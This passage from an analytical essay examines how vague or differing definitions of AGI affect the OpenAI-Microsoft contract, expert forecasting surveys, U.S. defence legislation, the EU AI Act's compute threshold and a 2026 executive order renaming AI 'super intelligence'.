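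Two months later OpenAI and Microsoft amended the contract. The announcement by OpenAI (2026) on 27 April doesn't mention AGI. OpenAI's payments to Microsoft now continue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and the technology journalist Mary Jo Foley, in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again* (2026), both take this phrase to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies. They are very probably right about the payments and the exclusive rights. It is less certain that the contract no longer mentions AGI anywhere, because the announcement leaves out two of the October terms. One covered Microsoft's access to research methods. The other limited the computing power Microsoft could use if it built AGI from OpenAI's technology before anyone had declared AGI.

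It is hard to say how much harm the vagueness did. OpenAI never declared AGI under the contract, so the companies never had to find out what the clause meant. TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* describes months of uncertainty about who would decide, and weeks of speculation that the partnership was deteriorating. But the companies were also negotiating over OpenAI's change of legal structure and its wish to use other clouds, and they might have rewritten the contract anyway. The clause also helped them in 2019 by letting them sign a deal without settling a question that seemed remote. This fits Toner's view that the word was useful while AGI was far away.

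Fixed dates also have a drawback. OpenAI must keep paying through 2030, up to the cap, even if its systems transform the economy in 2027, and Microsoft's licence ends after 2032 even if little has changed by then. The companies stopped trying to tie their rights to a major event and agreed on rights that an accountant can check. Fortunately, they did so before Brockman welcomed "the AGI era" in September. Under the October terms, Microsoft's lawyers would have wanted to know whether his remark counted as a declaration of AGI.

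### Surveys that ask about different things

Cotra's remark that a small change of definition can double or triple a forecast may be an understatement. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked thousands of AI researchers when machines would reach "high-level machine intelligence" and "full automation of labour". Sarma and colleagues give the median answers as 2047 and 2116, a gap of 69 years.

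The survey's wording doesn't support Sarma and colleagues' explanation for the gap, which is that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability. If they were right, the gap would be a clear example of the split between what systems can do and what happens to society. In the survey, high-level machine intelligence meant that unaided machines could do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation meant that machines could be built to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. The survey's instructions for both were to "think feasibility, not adoption".

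Occupations consist of tasks, so it is hard to see how machines could do every task in 2047 but not every occupation until 2116. More likely, the two questions made people think of different things. Someone asked about tasks may imagine translating a page or folding a shirt, while someone asked about occupations may imagine a nurse on a night shift. If so, most of the 69-year gap between the forecasts comes from the wording of the questions.

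Sarma and colleagues report that, even when the definition stays the same, different ways of asking about one event can move the estimate by ten to fifteen years. For example, a survey can ask for the year by which an event has a 50% chance of happening, or for the chance that it happens by a given year, and the two questions get inconsistent answers.

The survey's forecasts also changed a lot while its definitions stayed fixed. Between 2022 and 2023, a period that included the release of ChatGPT, the median for high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, and the median for full automation moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. The shared direction of these shifts is more informative than either date. The estimates for full automation probably weren't very firm to begin with, since they moved by about half a century after a year's news.

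The forecasting site Metaculus avoids some of these problems by listing tests that a system must pass. Its easier question, about "weakly general AI", requires a single system to pass a Turing test, work out what ambiguous pronouns refer to, do well on the mathematics section of the SAT (an American college entrance exam), and learn the old video game Montezuma's Revenge. The harder question, about the "first general AI system", requires a system to pass a longer and more hostile Turing test, answer expert-level exam questions, solve programming problems, and use a robot to assemble a complicated model car.

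On Metaculus's list of AGI questions in July 2026, the forecast was August 2028 for the easier question, which about 1,800 people had answered, and October 2032 for the harder one, which about 1,900 had answered. Both groups were using the same site at the same time, so most of the four-year gap is probably due to the criteria, especially the robot requirement. Sarma and colleagues note that forecasts on such questions have fallen from about 50 years away to about five, even where the criteria include robotics.

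Lists of tests create a different problem, because the forecasts may depend partly on whether anyone bothers to run the tests. A company with a system that proves new theorems has little reason to make it play Montezuma's Revenge or build a toy Ferrari. Precise criteria make a forecast easier to settle, but they may not describe the event readers care about.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs a regular panel of experts, set a more demanding standard for desk work and no standard for robots. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree by 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming AGI arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050. The median for superforecasters,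 people with an unusually good record in forecasting competitions, was 2047.

A newspaper reporting the date can easily drop the words "assuming that it did arrive". Someone who gives an 80% chance of AGI by 2100, and an even chance that it comes by 2050 if it comes at all, gives it only a 40% chance by 2050, so their overall median is later than 2050.

The next table sorts the gaps by what differs between the two forecasts.

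| Forecasts compared | What differs | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023: every task and every occupation | Wording | 69 years |
| AI Impacts, high-level machine intelligence: 2022 and 2023 | A year's news; who answered | 13 years |
| Metaculus, July 2026: easier and harder question | Criteria | About 4 years |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2026: experts and superforecasters | Who answered | 3 years |
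| Metaculus's harder question and the institute's experts | Criteria, who answered, and the assumption of arrival by 2100 | About 18 years |

Working out how much each cause contributed to the 18 years in the last row would require asking both groups both questions. Neither definition is consistently stricter than the other. A system could outperform every lawyer and accountant but be unable to build the car, or it could build the car and pass the exams but be a mediocre lawyer. All these forecasts predate Astra, so the forecasters may have changed their dates since.

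Forecasters would still disagree if they used better definitions. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions. Lee and Cotra shared a definition of self-sufficient AI and still disagreed, but they could discover that robots were the main reason. Without a shared definition, two people who give dates for "AGI" may not disagree at all, or may disagree much more than the dates suggest.

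An official could be misled by treating one of these dates as a deadline. A ministry that plans to retrain workers by 2047, because experts expect "AGI" then, would be relying on answers to the survey's question about tasks, which conflict with the answers to its question about occupations. Sarma and colleagues advise governments to plan for several possible futures and to choose observable events that would make them reconsider, such as AI completing software projects that take several weeks without human help, or the automation of more than half of AI research. They would let evidence about capabilities guide safety measures and evidence about jobs guide workforce policy, so an official who followed their advice would have little use for an AGI date.

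### A definition that Congress dropped

In July 2025 Senator Mike Rounds introduced *S. 2604* (2025), a U.S. Senate bill that would have required the Pentagon to set up an Artificial General Intelligence Steering Committee. The bill would have defined AGI in American law as AI systems "with the potential to match or exceed human intelligence across most cognitive tasks", as distinct from narrow systems for specific tasks.

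This would have been a weak legal test. It resembles Google DeepMind's 2023 definition, including the undefined "most", and adds the word "potential". A lawyer could argue that a mediocre chatbot has the potential to match human intelligence because its developers might improve it.

The annual defence act kept the idea of a committee but not its name or the definition. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (U.S. Congress, 2025) created an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee of senior defence officials. The section uses "artificial general intelligence" four times without defining it, though it defines "innovation ecosystem". Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, confirms that an earlier version of the act contained a definition like the one in the bill.

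The omission does little harm here, because nobody gains or loses a right when AGI arrives. The committee has to study where AI is heading, what America's adversaries might do with it, and how commanders could override it. Its remit covers all systems more advanced than today's, including any that "approach or achieve" AGI, so officials can start work without deciding where AGI begins. They will need to be more careful in their findings, which are due to Congress by 31 January 2027. Congress would learn very little from a sentence such as "China may achieve AGI by 2030" unless the officials explained what they meant by AGI.

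### Counting operations

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates general models without using the concept of AGI. It applies to a "general-purpose AI model", one that "displays significant generality" and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. This definition does not compare the model with people, so a model can meet it while being worse than a typical adult at everything it does. That is close to how Agüera y Arcas and Norvig understood generality.

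The Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models that pose a "systemic risk". Their developers must, among other things, test them for dangerous behaviour and report serious incidents. Regulators presume that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 individual calculations. A developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can add models below that threshold.

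A common rule of thumb puts the number of operations at six times the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) times the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in the training text. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens it would need 1.02 × 10^25, just over the threshold, but the two models would be almost equally capable. The threshold is therefore a crude measure of danger, and it becomes cruder as developers learn to get more capability from each operation. Its great advantage is that a company can work out before training whether the stricter rules are likely to apply, which no definition of AGI allows.

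Two companion bills in the American Congress, by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, reportedly use the same number. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the bills would pause work on systems above 10^25 operations until a federal review process was running, and would permanently ban superintelligence. Violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. Both bills are still in committee. The pause would be much easier to enforce than the ban, because a prosecutor can count operations but would have to persuade a jury that a system was superintelligent. Engineers facing such penalties would also need to know in advance what the law prohibited.

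### Super intelligence by executive order

The American government now has an official meaning for "super intelligence", but it differs from the one Toner had in mind when she suggested the word. On 29 September 2026, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* explains that federal agencies must use the new term in their letters, websites, reports and other documents, but that existing laws, regulations and contracts keep the old one.

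For now, the order uses the definition of artificial intelligence from a 2020 law. The U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. § 9401 (Definitions)* describes a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, points out that the phrase was already a term of art. It now refers to systems far beyond human ability and, under the order's definition, seems to include spam filters too.

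On the day of the order, President Trump and the leaders of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor, and oversight by a board committee. IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes the accord at length, and the quoted passages contain no definition of super intelligence. The commitments hardly need one because, as Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI* describes them, they apply to companies that develop and deploy frontier models, meaning the most advanced ones, and don't depend on a model reaching some level of intelligence. "Frontier" is vague too, but the accord is voluntary, and the six companies that signed it presumably know whether they are included.

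A new legal definition could matter more than the new name. The order gives the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose one. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the American law firm Arnold & Porter, explains that the proposal must consider whether to modify, expand or replace the existing definition of AI, and that only Congress can change the law. Suppose a law requires agencies to test any AI they use to screen benefit applications. If Congress replaced the definition with one that covered only frontier models, a simple screening program could become exempt from testing without anyone having decided that it was safe.

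Until then, the change mostly creates extra work. Mondaq advises federal contractors to confirm, where necessary, that the new wording hasn't changed their requirements, and warns of confusion if state laws keep the old terms. The change may be especially awkward for the Pentagon's steering committee. Officials must now write "super intelligence" for AI in documents like its report to Congress, but the law tells the committee to consider systems that might achieve artificial general intelligence. The report could therefore use "super intelligence" for systems that are not yet as intelligent as a person.
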